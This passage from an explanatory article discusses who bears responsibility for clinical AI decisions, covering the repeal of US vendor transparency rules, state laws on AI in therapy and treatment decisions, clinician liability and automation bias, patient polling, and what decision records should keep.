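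The government gave its reasons in the proposed version, published in the Federal Register (2025). Vendors had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened it. ONC had predicted that this kind of transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but it saw no sign of those savings. The rules also covered vendors of certified records but not the many other companies selling similar tools.

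The last point is fair, but the lack of evidence is less persuasive, because the requirement had existed for only a year and few people outside a hospital would know what its staff had read. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed removing the requirement, and some pointed out that the main readers were the committees that buy and supervise software. With the required information, such a committee could have asked useful questions about Epic's first sepsis model before installing it. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the information to a nutrition label.

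The repeal also makes the anti-discrimination rule harder to follow. Vendors had to disclose whether a tool used specific demographic data (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). A clinic still has to look for tools that use race, sex or age, but its vendor will no longer have to say which ones do. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 items into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small practice may lack the bargaining power.

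### State laws on who decides

Some American states have passed laws about who may make the treatment decision. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, is one of the strictest. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may produce recommendations or treatment plans only with "review and approval by the licensed professional". Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

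The therapy warnings described in this article would mostly comply with that law, as long as the therapist decides what to do. But the law also forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read broadly, this could cover software that predicts from questionnaires that a patient will still be depressed in a month. Legislators were probably thinking of chatbots and of software that reads faces or voices, but the wording doesn't make that clear.

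A 2025 Nevada law bars mental health providers from using AI in direct patient care but allows them to use it for administrative work. In Texas, practitioners may use AI to recommend a course of treatment if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. In California, insurers can decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary only if a licensed clinician makes that decision. Utah, by contrast, has allowed AI a larger role in prescription renewals.

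All of these laws are easier to enforce against a company that has no clinician than against a clinic whose clinicians approve everything in seconds, because a regulator can check for a signature more easily than it can tell how much thought went into it.

### Should the clinician bear the responsibility?

In a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, argue that clinicians must stay responsible for treatment decisions no matter how accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News summarises the commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

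One argument for holding clinicians accountable rests on a difference between diagnosis and treatment. A diagnosis can be correct, but choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Patients often have other illnesses or goals that the trials behind a guideline didn't cover, so departing from the guideline can be good medicine, and "someone must answer for that deviation". Software can't answer for it because it faces no consequences. A clinician who will see the patient again has a reason to think harder about what could go wrong. The American Medical Association also holds that physicians remain responsible for clinical judgement when AI supports their decisions.

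Having something to lose can make a doctor put off a treatment change that the patient needs, so it doesn't always lead to better decisions.

The main objection to requiring a clinician's approval is that it makes clinicians responsible for errors they had no real chance of finding. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that the requirement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have too little time and attention. In its example, an AI tool flags a thyroid lump that the doctor believes is harmless. Accepting the result could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while rejecting it means extra paperwork and possible liability if the lump turns out to be cancer. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describes a "superhuman burden" on doctors, who have to avoid both trusting wrong advice and dismissing right advice, often without knowing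 how the software reached its answer.

The experiments on automation bias support the objection, because even physicians trained to evaluate AI followed a lot of wrong advice.

But Parsons and Rodman answer part of the objection by writing that responsibility is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor with 30 seconds per recommendation can't do much reasoning, so by their standard, a clinic that sets this limit can't expect the doctor to take full responsibility.

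A doctor can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. The woman's doctor should explain to her what happened and help to put it right, whoever caused the error. Whether the doctor is to blame depends on what a careful doctor could have found. If the screen gave the date of the potassium test, the doctor could have noticed that it was five months old. If the software had shown the old result with today's date, a careful doctor would probably have been misled too, and the blame should fall mainly on the maker. Makers are also better placed to prevent that kind of error, since one correction protects patients at every clinic that uses the software.

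Making companies pay for more of these injuries could raise prices or keep some useful tools off the market. It could also make clinicians less careful, but that risk is small if they remain liable for mistakes they could reasonably have caught.

### What patients want

Patients seem to value a clinician's oversight. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll published in November 2026 in which over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. Patients were also more open to this than health care providers assumed.

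Poll respondents who agree to AI "with a clinician's review" probably imagine a doctor who reads the record and thinks about the case. They might answer differently if they knew that the doctor was approving 200 recommendations a day, or couldn't see the test result that mattered, so the poll doesn't show that patients would accept every form of review.

### What the record has to contain

Nobody can divide responsibility fairly without knowing what the software recommended, why, and what the clinician did with it. For the lisinopril case, a useful record would contain at least the following:

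| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The software's version and settings, including any instructions to a language model | Whether the clinic had switched off a warning about old test results |
| The patient data it used, with dates, and any data it lacked | That the potassium result was five months old |
| The exact recommendation and explanation on the screen | Whether the doctor could see the date |
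| Who saw it, when, and what else they opened | Whether the doctor read the hospital letter |
| The decision, the reason for it and any changes | Whether the doctor considered potassium at all |
| The final order and what the patient actually took | Whether she was taking 20 mg when she collapsed |
| Later results, complaints and corrections | Whether the same error had affected other patients |

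Saving the original answer is especially important with a language model, because the same question can produce a different answer later, as happened with Goh and colleagues' chest pain case.

American record systems already have to collect some of this. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) says that certified software must let users give feedback on a recommendation and must be able to export that feedback with the recommendation, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) doesn't list this requirement among the removals. However, the requirement covers only "evidence-based" tools, such as guideline prompts, and not predictive ones. The export also doesn't have to include the software's version or the patient data it used, so the export alone wouldn't show why the software proposed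 20 mg.

Good records can also reveal problems that no single case would. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84%. These figures became public only because the government had kept records and a campaign group sued to get them.

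Records also have to last long enough to be useful. Under the EU's AI Act, clinics will have to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. A clinic that deletes its logs after six months could therefore destroy the best evidence, including evidence that would have cleared the doctor, before the patient knows she has a claim.
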